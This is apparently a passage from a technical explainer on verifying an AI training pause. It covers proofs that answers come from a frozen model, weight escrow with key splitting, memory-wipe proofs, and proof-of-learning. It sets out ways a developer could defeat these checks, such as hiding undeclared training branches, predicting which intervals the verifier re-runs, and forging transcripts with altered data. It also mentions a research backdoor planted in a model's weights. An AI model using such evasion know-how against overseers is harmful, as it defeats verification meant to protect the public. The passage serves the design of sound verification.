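For each request, the prover records the numbers that the model computes while producing its answer. In simplified form, the prover then expands this record with an error-correcting code, which spreads any false entry across much of the encoded record, and commits to the result with a Merkle tree. It reveals the entries at positions determined by a hash of the commitment, so it can't choose positions that avoid a false entry. If a false encoded record differed from every valid one in at least half its positions, 100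 random checks would all miss the differences with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Random masking keeps the revealed entries from exposing the weights.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. It shows that the prover knows weights matching the commitment and that an integer version of the model with those weights ranks this token highest given the preceding text. That text can be at most 1,024 tokens long. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser criterion than "ranked highest". Solberg, whose Sable is a rival system, says that FlashProve does not check random sampling and that it accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one.

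The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly released Meta model with about 400 billion weights. They used a version that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only part of the network, about 17 billion weights. On one H100 GPU, the prover handled about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 18.8 MB, and checking it without a GPU took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

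Help Net Security reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with running the same model on eight H100s in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, specifies that the comparison is with processing prompts. Earlier systems were far slower. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to figures from Anthropic's technical report cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its measured rate.

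Given the compute each proof takes, a developer could prove a sample of its answers instead of every one, with the verifier picking the sample after the answers have gone out. For a model like Maverick, proving 10,000 full-length requests a day would take about 26 hours of H100 time, or slightly more than one GPU running around the clock.

### Connecting the proof to the log

A FlashProve commitment is a different value from the SHA-256 hash of the snapshot, and an outsider can't compute one from the other. The simplest solution is for the developer to log the FlashProve commitment before the pause begins. Any answer proved against that commitment comes from weights that existed before the pause.

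Solberg puts the limit for one commitment at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at the 24 per batch used in the tests. After that, the developer must commit again, and it could swap in other weights when it does. To prevent this, the developer could prepare several commitments and log them all before the pause.

A harder problem is that the proof covers an integer version of the model, whereas companies usually serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In the tests Solberg cites, FlashProve's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. At the 6.8 percent rate, if differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched at every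 position, Ticong reports. An honest developer would therefore have to serve the integer model or rely on the looser criterion, under which some answers from a slightly retrained model might also pass.

If the developer serves the integer model, someone with access to both files should also repeat the conversion from the snapshot. Otherwise the proofs would tie the answers to old weights but not to the file the developer declared.

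Anthropic acknowledges that FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and reveals the model's architecture, and that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The fast verifier, written in C++, gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof but has no formal guarantee of its own. Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype, and Ticong found that its code repository is labelled unmaintained and that Anthropic has not announced any use of it in its Claude services.

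Other designs avoid some of these limits but have drawbacks of their own:

- Sable proves a whole reply, including the random sampling, and its commitment serves any number of proofs. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.
- FlashProve-Next, by an independent researcher, leaves the floating-point model as it is and checks random samples of the computation. With the default settings, just under half the tokens in every answer could break the sampling rule, so a newer model could write them. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the proving cost by a factor of 6.6.
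- TensorCommitments is much cheaper. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, have the prover commit to the activations and then open selected layers, which adds 0.97 percent to the prover's time for LLaMA2, an older Meta model. The guarantee against wrong answers is only statistical, and the scheme gives the verifier the model, which a developer with secret weights would not accept.

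### A snapshot in public and a newer model inside

Suppose a developer logs a commitment to its snapshot on 31 August and announces a pause on 1 September. For two months, it provides valid proofs that every public answer came from the snapshot. During that time, its researchers use a newer model internally, which the proofs don't cover because they apply only to public answers.

Claims (1), (2) and (3) hold for the public model. Claim (3) holds because the model's weights never changed. The proofs don't support any of these claims for the newer model, because none of the proofs is about that model.

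Claim (4) depends on when the newer model was trained. If the developer finished the model in August and trained nothing afterwards, claim (4) is true. If the developer made it in September by training a copy of the snapshot, the model is an undeclared branch and claim (4) is false. The public proofs would be the same in either case. They would also leave claim (5) open, because the verifier hasn't seen the developer's best system.

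Requiring proofs for internal answers would solve this only if the verifier first had a complete account of what the developer's machines had computed. A verifier can demand a proof for any public answer because customers have copies, but only the developer has the internal answers, and it can leave out every one that came from the newer model.

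## Depositing frozen weights with a custodian

If a developer deletes, loses or refuses to produce its snapshot, the verifier has nothing to compare with the logged 32-byte hash. A custodian, a third party that holds a sealed copy of the weights, would keep the file available whatever the developer did.

Software contracts already use this kind of arrangement, called escrow. A company that buys specialised software often gets a program it can run but not the source code it would need to repair it if the supplier went bankrupt. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, and the contract lists the events that entitle the customer to a copy. The supplier keeps its own copy and continues developing it. A paused developer could likewise keep a copy of its weights and continue training it, so the purpose of a deposit has to be clear from the start.

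### Three purposes

The most modest purpose of a deposit is to keep a reference copy. A verifier could use it to re-run disputed answers or compare the snapshot with newer weights, neither of which is possible with a hash. The copy supports claim (1) and gives a check of claim (2) or (3) a fixed starting point. A dated copy could also help a verifier check whether a model meets rules about its age. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

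A more ambitious purpose is to deprive the developer of the weights. A developer that no longer has the snapshot can't train a copy of it, so a successful deposit would bear directly on claim (4). The developer could still train from an older checkpoint or start a new model from scratch. It also couldn't serve the deposited model to customers, so the method would suit only unreleased models.

The deposit could also be security for a promise, like the money a tenant leaves with a landlord. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could use escrow to reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would hand money, assets or computing resources to a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and find three difficulties with it. A country could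 wait to get its deposit back before breaking its promise, a deposit large enough to deter it from doing so might be politically impossible, and a country with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force.

Weights are poor collateral for a paused developer because it can keep a copy and lose nothing if the custodian keeps the deposit. The custodian could hurt the developer only by giving the weights to a rival or publishing them, and publishing a model dangerous enough to justify a pause would harm everyone else too. Chips are better collateral because nobody can copy them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A company could make a similar arrangement, but someone would still have to detect the breach.

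Hardly anyone seems to have proposed depositing weights for the length of a pause. Patell and Guest write about a state's money and chips rather than weights. Cankaya's draft rule has developers send a commitment for every checkpoint and keep the contents private. *Proof of retention*, a post about preserving retired models, mentions escrow only as a riskier alternative to its own proposal. There is no standard procedure, so a developer and a verifier would have to assemble one from existing tools.

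### A deposit from start to finish

The two sides first decide what to deposit. The weights alone are enough for a later comparison, and one trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 TB. If the developer wants to resume training exactly from the deposited copy, the deposit must include the whole training state. Two running averages per weight, at 4 bytes each, would add 8 TB. The developer logs a hash of the complete deposit before the pause begins.

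The developer then encrypts the deposit with a random key and gives the encrypted file to the custodian, which cannot read it. If the developer also logs a hash of the encrypted file, the custodian can show at any time, without the key, that it still has the right bytes.

If the custodian holds the decryption key, one corrupt employee could take the model. If only the developer holds it, the developer can make the deposit useless by claiming to have lost the key. Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, avoids both problems by dividing the key among several holders, a fixed number of whom must cooperate to recover it.

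In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 4x. Three holders each get one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve if more than two holders must agree. For example, finding the key k in y = k + ax + bx² takes three points.

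For a pause, the five holders might be the developer, the custodian, a government agency, an independent evaluator and a rival company, with any three able to open the deposit. The developer could not open it alone or stop the other four from opening it.

The holders should open the deposit once at the start, on a machine that both sides have inspected. The machine decrypts the file, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the log. This also tests the shares, since a dishonest developer could hand out pieces of the wrong key.

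A matching hash shows that the custodian has the logged file, but *Proof of retention* points out that the file could be all zeros. Somebody therefore has to run the model to check. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the computation requires full access to the weights, so the machine needs them decrypted.

Fluent answers aren't a sufficient test, because a two-year-old model can give them too. It would be better to repeat prompts that outside evaluators gave the model before the pause and compare the answers with the ones they recorded, though a slightly different version of the model might still pass. Microsoft and NVIDIA make a similar point in a joint paper, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They say that tests show how a model behaves but can't identify the file, however many a company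 runs. Their advice is for companies that download open models, but a custodian is in much the same position. It needs the hash to identify the file and the test run to check that the model works.

The contract also has to say when the holders may reopen the deposit and what they may release. For a routine comparison with a later model, they might release only the result. If the developer lost its own copy in a fire, they would give it the whole file. If a breach is suspected, the developer will probably deny it, so the contract needs to name someone to resolve the dispute.

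When the pause ends, the developer can retrieve the file and check its hash, which protects against a careless or dishonest custodian. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. The hash would expose such a change.

The custodian should keep a copy of the weights after the pause ends, because a reference copy becomes most useful once training restarts and there are new weights to compare it with. Collateral should also stay in place after the pause, since a verifier may not discover a breach until then.

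### Erasing every other copy

Depriving a developer of its weights requires erasing every copy except the custodian's. A model in regular use may be on serving machines, research clusters and backup drives, and outside evaluators may have copies too. Two terabytes of weights fit on a single ordinary drive, and a quantized version takes even less space. The custodian knows only what it received, so it does not know whether the developer kept a copy.

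A partial answer is a cryptographic method called a proof of secure erasure. The verifier fills a device's memory with random data and then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the device answers correctly, it must be storing the random data, which leaves no room for anything else. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from data-erasure tools, which are meant to make old data unrecoverable even by advanced forensic methods. A proof of secure erasure only shows that the device has filled its memory with the new data.

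Perito and Tsudik introduced the first such protocol that works in software in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). A cheating device could keep its old data and get the answers from an accomplice, so until 2019 every software protocol of this kind assumed that the device was cut off from all others during the test. Bursuc and colleagues replaced that assumption with a time limit too short for a distant accomplice to answer. They had in mind cheap connected gadgets infected with malware, but their method also works on larger machines.

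The engineering firm Amodo Design tried it on AI hardware and published the results in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*. Sending enough random data to fill a full rack, about 500 TB, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. The firm instead had each machine generate the filler from a short seed. Every memory location gets a label,

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

where n is the location's number, H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are earlier locations. Because each label depends on earlier ones, a machine that discarded some labels to make room for model weights would have to redo a long series of hashes when the verifier asked for them.

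The test is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the machine can compute before the time limit and γ is the fewest it needs to rebuild a missing label. The processor in the test computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so with a limit of one millisecond, q was 40,900. Amodo Design set γ at 65,536.

This security takes a lot of computation because the machine computes far more labels than it keeps. Filling 130 GiB of memory as a single graph of labels would take 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 61 hours. Splitting the memory into chunks and working on them in parallel was much faster, with an estimated time of about 43 minutes when the measurements were scaled up to a compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system.

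That estimate leaves out the disks, which are the slowest part. The team filled a 1 TB drive in about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second. At the same speed, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this. Nobody tested this estimate by wiping a whole GB200 rack. The firm corrected its first published wipe times, which had left out part of the security requirement.

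Amodo Design expects a stripped-down operating system to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped in total. That is enough space for a small adapter but not for a 2 TB model. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, its program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached drive. One reader took the results to mean that more than 100 TB remained unwiped, which might describe a rack whose disks the verifier skipped.

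Even if engineers solve the speed problem and wipe every gigabyte, the verifier must still test all the machines at once, because otherwise the developer could move the weights from one disk to another between tests. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design lists them as an open problem. Neither the wipe nor the tests would cover a drive that an employee had put in a drawer the week before, so the developer can prove only that particular machines no longer hold the model, not that no copy exists anywhere.

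Taking away a developer's weights therefore provides little evidence for claim (4) if the developer is willing to cheat. It may still help an honest company that wants to keep its own staff from using a model, since an employee would first have to find a hidden copy. Amodo Design instead intends memory wipes to help a verifier check that a developer has declared all the work on its machines.

### A new target for thieves

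A reference copy doesn't require anyone to erase anything, but it creates another file to steal. A custodian that served several companies would hold several of the world's most valuable models in one place.

Encryption and key splitting address much of this objection. In the example above, a thief would need the encrypted file and three of the five key shares, which are held by organisations with different staff and security systems. This protection ends whenever the holders open the deposit, because the decrypted weights then exist on some machine, so they should open it rarely and choose the machine carefully.

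The developer could also require its custodian to meet the security standard in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which proposes 262 controls for protecting weights against organised cybercriminals and insiders. An organisation could introduce these controls over six to 12 months. A developer that fears a foreign intelligence service would want stronger security.

Another reply is to keep the deposit under seal on the developer's premises. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's draft, describes a sealed audit room inside the data centre. The verifier's computer can examine the weights there, but the developer checks every message before it leaves, and only a signed verdict comes out. Tamper-evident housings and cameras protect the equipment, and a neutral party's computer in the same room could settle disputes. The post presents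 this as a proposal that still needs extensive work.

Storing a reference copy at the developer's own site loses little security. The developer could break the seal, but it couldn't replace the file without changing the hash. It could also destroy the file, so the agreement would have to treat destruction as a breach.

Secure hardware lets an auditor test deposited weights without seeing them. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, call this a verifiable clean room. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and both get a signed record of what ran. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried it on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. The secure mode slowed the work by 33 to 38 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent in ordinary use, mainly because the tools for inspecting the model's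 internals made the processors communicate more often. Tinfoil, which sells the service, published these results on its blog. Physical attacks on such hardware remain a concern.

Governments that distrust each other may not agree to keep the weights in a building that either of them controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that includes a data centre which both sides have verified and which can run computations without exposing private data. Frozen weights could be deposited there instead of with a single custodian. According to the paper, this sort of verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

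The developer could also do without a custodian. Under the scheme in *Proof of retention*, it registers the file's fingerprint, keeps the file, and periodically publishes a short proof that it still has that file. The post calls this "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copies, and estimates storage at a few hundred dollars a year for a model of several terabytes. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, and the post suggests using such proofs to check that promise. An auditor would still have to confirm that the file was a real model.

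Retention proofs show that the file exists but don't give anyone else access to it. A developer that expects a comparison to reveal further training can delete the snapshot. The verifier will notice the missing proof but won't learn what the comparison would have shown, unless a custodian holds another copy. The less the verifier can infer from a missing proof, the easier it is to justify the added risk of theft that comes with a second copy. The case for a custodian is therefore stronger between rival governments than between two companies with a clear agreement, where a missing proof might be incriminating enough.

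### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE was promoting an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that could automate part of this. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, it keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions set by the model's builder. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the intended customer as a business that wants to run a confidential model on its own machines, while the model's provider wants only an approved application to use the weights.

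Before a machine can load the weights, it must request a single-use random challenge from a key broker, the program that controls the decryption key. The machine's processor, and its GPU if the policy requires it, then sign a report that ties the challenge to the running software and to a temporary encryption key. The broker checks that the signatures and certificates are valid, that none have been revoked, and that the report is fresh. If every check passes, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that software can open. The builder can withdraw access if conditions change.

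A custodian could use the same mechanism to enforce the conditions for release. For instance, the broker might give the key only to a machine running an agreed comparison program, so that no human handled the decrypted weights.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 conformance checks test the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows the specification, but a custodian would need a separate test on its own hardware. Help Net Security notes that if an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip, signatures made with it look just like genuine ones.

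The standard also assumes that the builder is the party that needs protection. The builder writes the release conditions, and nothing in the system restricts the copy on the builder's own servers. In a pause, the verifier would also have to approve the conditions, and someone other than the developer would have to run the broker. Even then, the broker's records would cover only requests for the deposited copy, and the developer could train another copy without requesting the key.

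## Proof-of-learning and how it is checked

To support claim (3), a developer that resumes training after a pause needs a record of how it got from the snapshot to its new weights. A proof-of-learning is a training transcript, which records a run's data order, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The verifier checks it by repeating parts of the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) credits research on proof-of-learning with the idea that a developer should be able to prove that a particular training process took place, not just report a hash of the final model.

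Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the method for two situations, neither closely related to pauses. The first is a dispute over who owns a model. A thief who copies a finished model has only the final weights, while the real owner can also produce weights from earlier stages of training. The second is training that a model's owner distributes among many helpers. The owner needs a way to check their work because a faulty or malicious helper might return weights without doing the training. In both situations, the prover has to show that it did the computation correctly.

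The method borrows from proof-of-work, in which a computer must show that it has completed a calculation requiring a lot of computation before it can use a service such as email. Proof-of-learning needs no artificial puzzle because training already requires a lot of computation. The developer trains as usual and only has to keep better records.

### What the prover logs

The transcript has four parts:

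- the weights at the start and after every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval
- the position in the dataset of every example in each batch
- a hash of those examples, so that the prover can't later invent data that fits the weights
- the settings, including the model's design, the optimizer, the error measure and the size of each step

The prover encrypts all this so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and timestamps it or publishes it in a public ledger. Otherwise a thief could copy the transcript and claim to have published it first. Jia and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest and may see both the weights and the data. A paused developer would probably allow this access only inside a sealed environment like those proposed for deposited weights.

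The verifier also needs the optimizer's running averages to repeat a step exactly. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training in scientific work, includes them in each checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues tested proof-of-learning on image classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of pictures. A developer using reinforcement learning would also have to save the attempts that the model generated during training. A verifier could then repeat the weight update, but would need a separate check that the model really produced those attempts.

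### Testing the starting weights

The verifier tests whether the weights in the first checkpoint look random. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were random numbers that happened to work well.

Developers usually draw a new model's first weights at random from a known distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of a layer's weights below each value with the share that the distribution predicts, and finds the largest gap. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the weights were random draws from that distribution. In the paper's experiments, the verifier rejected a transcript if the p-value for any layer fell below 0.01.

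The test detects training very quickly. On average, one of the two test models failed it after seven steps and the other after one, when both were barely better than guessing. The test can also reject honest starts. If 20 layers are tested independently at the 1 percent level, about 18 percent of honest starts would fail on at least one layer (1 − 0.99²⁰), so a verifier should set a stricter level for each layer.

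A run that resumes from a snapshot starts from trained weights, so it would always fail a check that the starting weights are random. Jia and colleagues therefore require a "chain of trust", in which the starting weights come with their own proof-of-learning, and so on back to a random start. An honest developer's chance of passing the whole chain is the product of its chances at each link, so a 95 percent chance at each of five links gives only a 77 percent chance overall. But claim (3) covers only training after the snapshot, so the verifier can stop at the snapshot. It hashes the first checkpoint in the transcript and compares the result with the hash that the developer logged before the pause.

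### Re-running an interval

The verifier next loads a checkpoint Wₜ and repeats the k steps that follow it, using the logged data and settings. This gives it weights W′ₜ₊ₖ, which it compares with the next checkpoint in the transcript. The interval passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where t is the step at which the interval begins, Wₜ₊ₖ is the checkpoint that the prover logged k steps later, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. One choice for d is the ℓ₂ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

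*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if every interval satisfies an inequality of this kind. The verifier usually tests only some of the intervals, so an invalid log can pass.

### Why there has to be a tolerance

If computers did exact arithmetic, δ could be zero and the verifier could simply compare hashes. But rounding affects repeated training just as it affects repeated answers, and each training step also starts from weights that already contain the errors of the steps before. Jia and colleagues therefore add a noise term to the usual training step:

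Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η·gₜ + zₜ

where η·gₜ is the usual update and zₜ is the noise from the hardware and its software. They prove that if the noise at each step is independent, the entropy of the run grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy here measures the uncertainty about which path the weights take, and linear growth in entropy means that the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

Their experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on the datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Training took 200 passes through the data, or epochs, of 390 steps each, for a total of 78,000 steps. The researchers repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same batches and measured how far apart the results were. They divided each distance by d_ref, the distance between two models of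 the same design trained independently on the same data. A value of 1 therefore means that the repeated run ended as far from the original as an unrelated model would. The largest errors in *Proof-of-Learning*, using ℓ₂ distance, were:

| What the researchers repeated | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

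Repeating a whole run is thus useless as a check, even when the prover is honest. Using deterministic operations, a software option that fixes the order of some calculations, reduced the error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A later scheme, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, addresses the noise directly and claims to need much less storage and time.

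Proof-of-learning instead keeps the intervals short, so that errors have little time to build up. The tolerance has to satisfy

maxₜ ε(t) < δ ≪ d_ref

where ε(t) is the distance by which an honest re-run of the interval starting at step t misses. If δ is too small, the verifier rejects honest work. If it is too large, unrelated weights may pass. In their blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the inventors set δ about two orders of magnitude below d_ref. For ResNet-20, d_ref was about 71, so δ would be about 0.7. Re-running a single step missed by about 0.07 at most.

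The right tolerance also depends on the machines. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) report in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that errors about ten times smaller than the original ones were achievable only when the prover and verifier used the same machine. They also insist that the verifier should choose k, the interval between checkpoints. A prover that chose a long interval would force the verifier to accept a larger tolerance, which leaves more room for cheating.

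Even a well-chosen tolerance could let a small amount of extra training pass as noise. The distance reduces millions or billions of differences to one number, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints may fall below the threshold.

### Checking only the largest updates

Re-running every interval would take as much compute as the original training, so Jia and colleagues have the verifier rank the intervals in each epoch by how far the weights moved and re-run only the Q largest. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, because large steps overshoot, whereas a forged transcript is likely to contain a jump.

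In one test, a simple forgery joined two genuine training logs. The forger trained a new model from random weights for a while to produce the beginning of the transcript, and trained a stolen model for one more epoch to produce the end. Only the step joining the logs was fake. It changed the weights by about as much as the distance between unrelated models, so checking the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. Re-running the same number of randomly chosen steps would have found it with a probability of only 1 in 390.

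The paper acknowledges that a cheater who knows Q can get around this rule by making Q genuine but very large updates in each epoch, so that the verifier checks those instead of the false one. It suggests a larger Q, some random checks, or periodic tests of the model's performance, which such large updates would probably damage. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by several of the same authors, later showed that practical attacks on the method need little computation.

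*SciCheck* picks intervals at random instead. The prover first commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a Merkle tree. A fresh random number, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which intervals the verifier will re-run. The prover can't prepare for the choice, but random selection can easily miss a single jump in a long run, so a careful verifier would use both rules.

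### Storage and verification costs

A transcript takes up (E·S/k)·|W| of storage, where E is the number of epochs, S is the number of steps in each and |W| is the size of one checkpoint. The verifier re-runs E·Q·k steps out of E·S, which is a share Qk/S of the original training. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, according to Fang and colleagues, or 1.08 MB at 4 bytes each. With Q = 1, the formulas give:

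| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 216 MB | 100% |

Saving the weights with 2 bytes each would halve the storage, and Jia and colleagues found that this added little error. They also emphasise that saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers already do, keeps the error well below that of a full re-run. But the verifier then has only one interval per epoch to check, so it repeats the whole training run, as the last row shows. For a fixed Q, halving the storage by saving checkpoints half as often doubles the work of checking.

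The storage is trivial for ResNet-20 but not for a frontier model. A checkpoint with one trillion weights and the optimizer's averages takes about 10 TB, so 2,000 checkpoints would take 20,000 TB. *SciCheck* reduces this by letting the prover delete the intervals that the random draw did not select. The prover then stores at most one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected intervals at any time.

The verifier also has to see the training data for every step it repeats. If the data is private, the prover can publish only hashes at first and reveal the examples when the verifier asks for them, but over many epochs this still exposes a lot of the dataset. If the verifier repeats Qk of the S steps in each of E epochs, the expected share it sees is 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. With about 390 steps per epoch, repeating even one step in each of 200 epochs would reveal about 40 percent of the data. A single-epoch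 run would reveal only the share that the verifier repeats.

### An example with ten checkpoints

Suppose a developer resumes from its snapshot and declares 90 steps of training. It saves the weights at the start and after every 10 steps, which makes ten checkpoints with nine intervals between them. The distance d_ref is 70 and the verifier sets δ at 0.7. According to the transcript, the weights moved by these distances:

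3.0, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 2.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2

The verifier has a budget of two intervals and picks the first and the sixth. It re-runs 20 of the 90 steps, about 22 percent. Its results are 0.2 and 0.3 away from the logged checkpoints. Both distances are within the tolerance, so it accepts the transcript.

Suppose the developer added five undeclared steps to the sixth interval. When the verifier repeats the ten declared steps, it ends up 1.1 away from the logged checkpoint, and the transcript fails. If the developer had instead added them to the eighth interval, where the weights moved only 1.3, the verifier would not have checked that interval. The developer could have predicted this because it knows all nine distances before it submits the transcript. If the verifier had picked two intervals at random, it would have had a 2/9 chance (about 22 percent) of checking the eighth.

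### Four kinds of spoof

The inventors count a false proof as a successful attack only if it is cheap. In their definition, a "dishonest spoof" is a proof that passes verification and satisfies

E[C_A] < E[C_T]

where C_A is the attacker's cost, C_T is the cost of the original training and E[·] means the expected value. An attacker that spends as much as the original trainer has gained nothing by stealing the model. The paper describes four ways to attempt a spoof:

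- Retraining-based: the attacker reconstructs the owner's transcript exactly.
- Stochastic: the attacker builds a different but valid transcript that ends in the same weights.
- Structurally correct: the attacker builds a transcript that is invalid but still passes the verifier's checks.
- Distillation-based: the attacker builds a valid transcript for a modified version of the model that performs as well as the original.

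Noise makes it practically impossible to reconstruct a long run exactly. To produce a different transcript, the attacker might work backwards from the final weights, looking at each stage for earlier weights that one training step would turn into the later ones. Each attempt requires computing at least one gradient, so the attacker saves no computation over ordinary training. The method is also inaccurate. When the researchers worked backwards for 50 steps on ResNet-20, the error was 0.048 of d_ref, compared with 0.001 for honest single steps, and the weights they reached failed the test for a random start. They conjecture, but could not prove, that working backwards never takes less computation than training.

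### Claiming too much and claiming too little

This definition centers on computational effort because a thief wants credit for work it did not do. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which mentions a regulator as a possible verifier, likewise describes proof-of-learning as evidence that someone "has spent the effort" to train a model. A developer that breaks a pause has the opposite motive, because it wants to hide training that it promised not to do. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute also give developers a reason to understate their training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement of such rules currently relies on self-reporting.

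Making forgery require a lot of computation gives much less protection against this kind of cheating. Suppose a developer secretly trains for 20,000 steps, then forges a transcript that shows only 5,000, using as much computation as 30,000 more steps would take. The 2021 definition would not count this as a dishonest spoof, because the forgery took more computation than the training. It would still deceive the verifier about the pause, and a company with a large data centre might consider the extra computation minor. In a pause, any false transcript that passes verification has to count as a spoof, however much computation it took.

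A developer that trains an undeclared branch may not need to forge anything. The verifier could re-run every declared step and find no errors, because the steps that broke the pause are not in the transcript.

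## Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning

Within months of proof-of-learning being published, other researchers had built false transcripts that passed its checks. Most of these attacks were designed for people who had stolen a finished model, but some would also help a developer hide training done during a pause.

### Altering the data to fit the weights

A verifier who re-runs training steps cannot tell whether the logged data are natural. The inventors of proof-of-learning assumed that an attacker could modify the dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, used that assumption to break the protocol. They chose the intermediate checkpoints first, then altered images until training on them seemed to lead from one checkpoint to the next. They adapted the technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to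 make a model misclassify them.

The first version of their attack trained a new model normally, then used one altered batch to try to jump to the stolen weights at the end. This failed on CIFAR-10. After about as much computing time as honest training, the error was 0.28 of the distance between unrelated models, compared with 0.033 for an honest transcript. Fang and colleagues could not get it to work either. They note that one CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers while an update to ResNet-20 contains 270,000, so altering an image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. This somewhat understates what an attacker can alter, since a batch of 128 images contains 393,216 numbers, but neither team found a batch that worked.

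The later versions succeeded by exploiting the tolerance δ. The forger lays out checkpoints on a path from a random start to the stolen weights, with every gap smaller than δ. The altered images then only have to keep the model almost still during a re-run, because its starting point is already within δ of the next checkpoint. To create the random start, the forger draws numbers from the required distribution and arranges them to lie as close as possible to the stolen weights. The test for a random start doesn't detect this arrangement because it checks the values and ignores their order.

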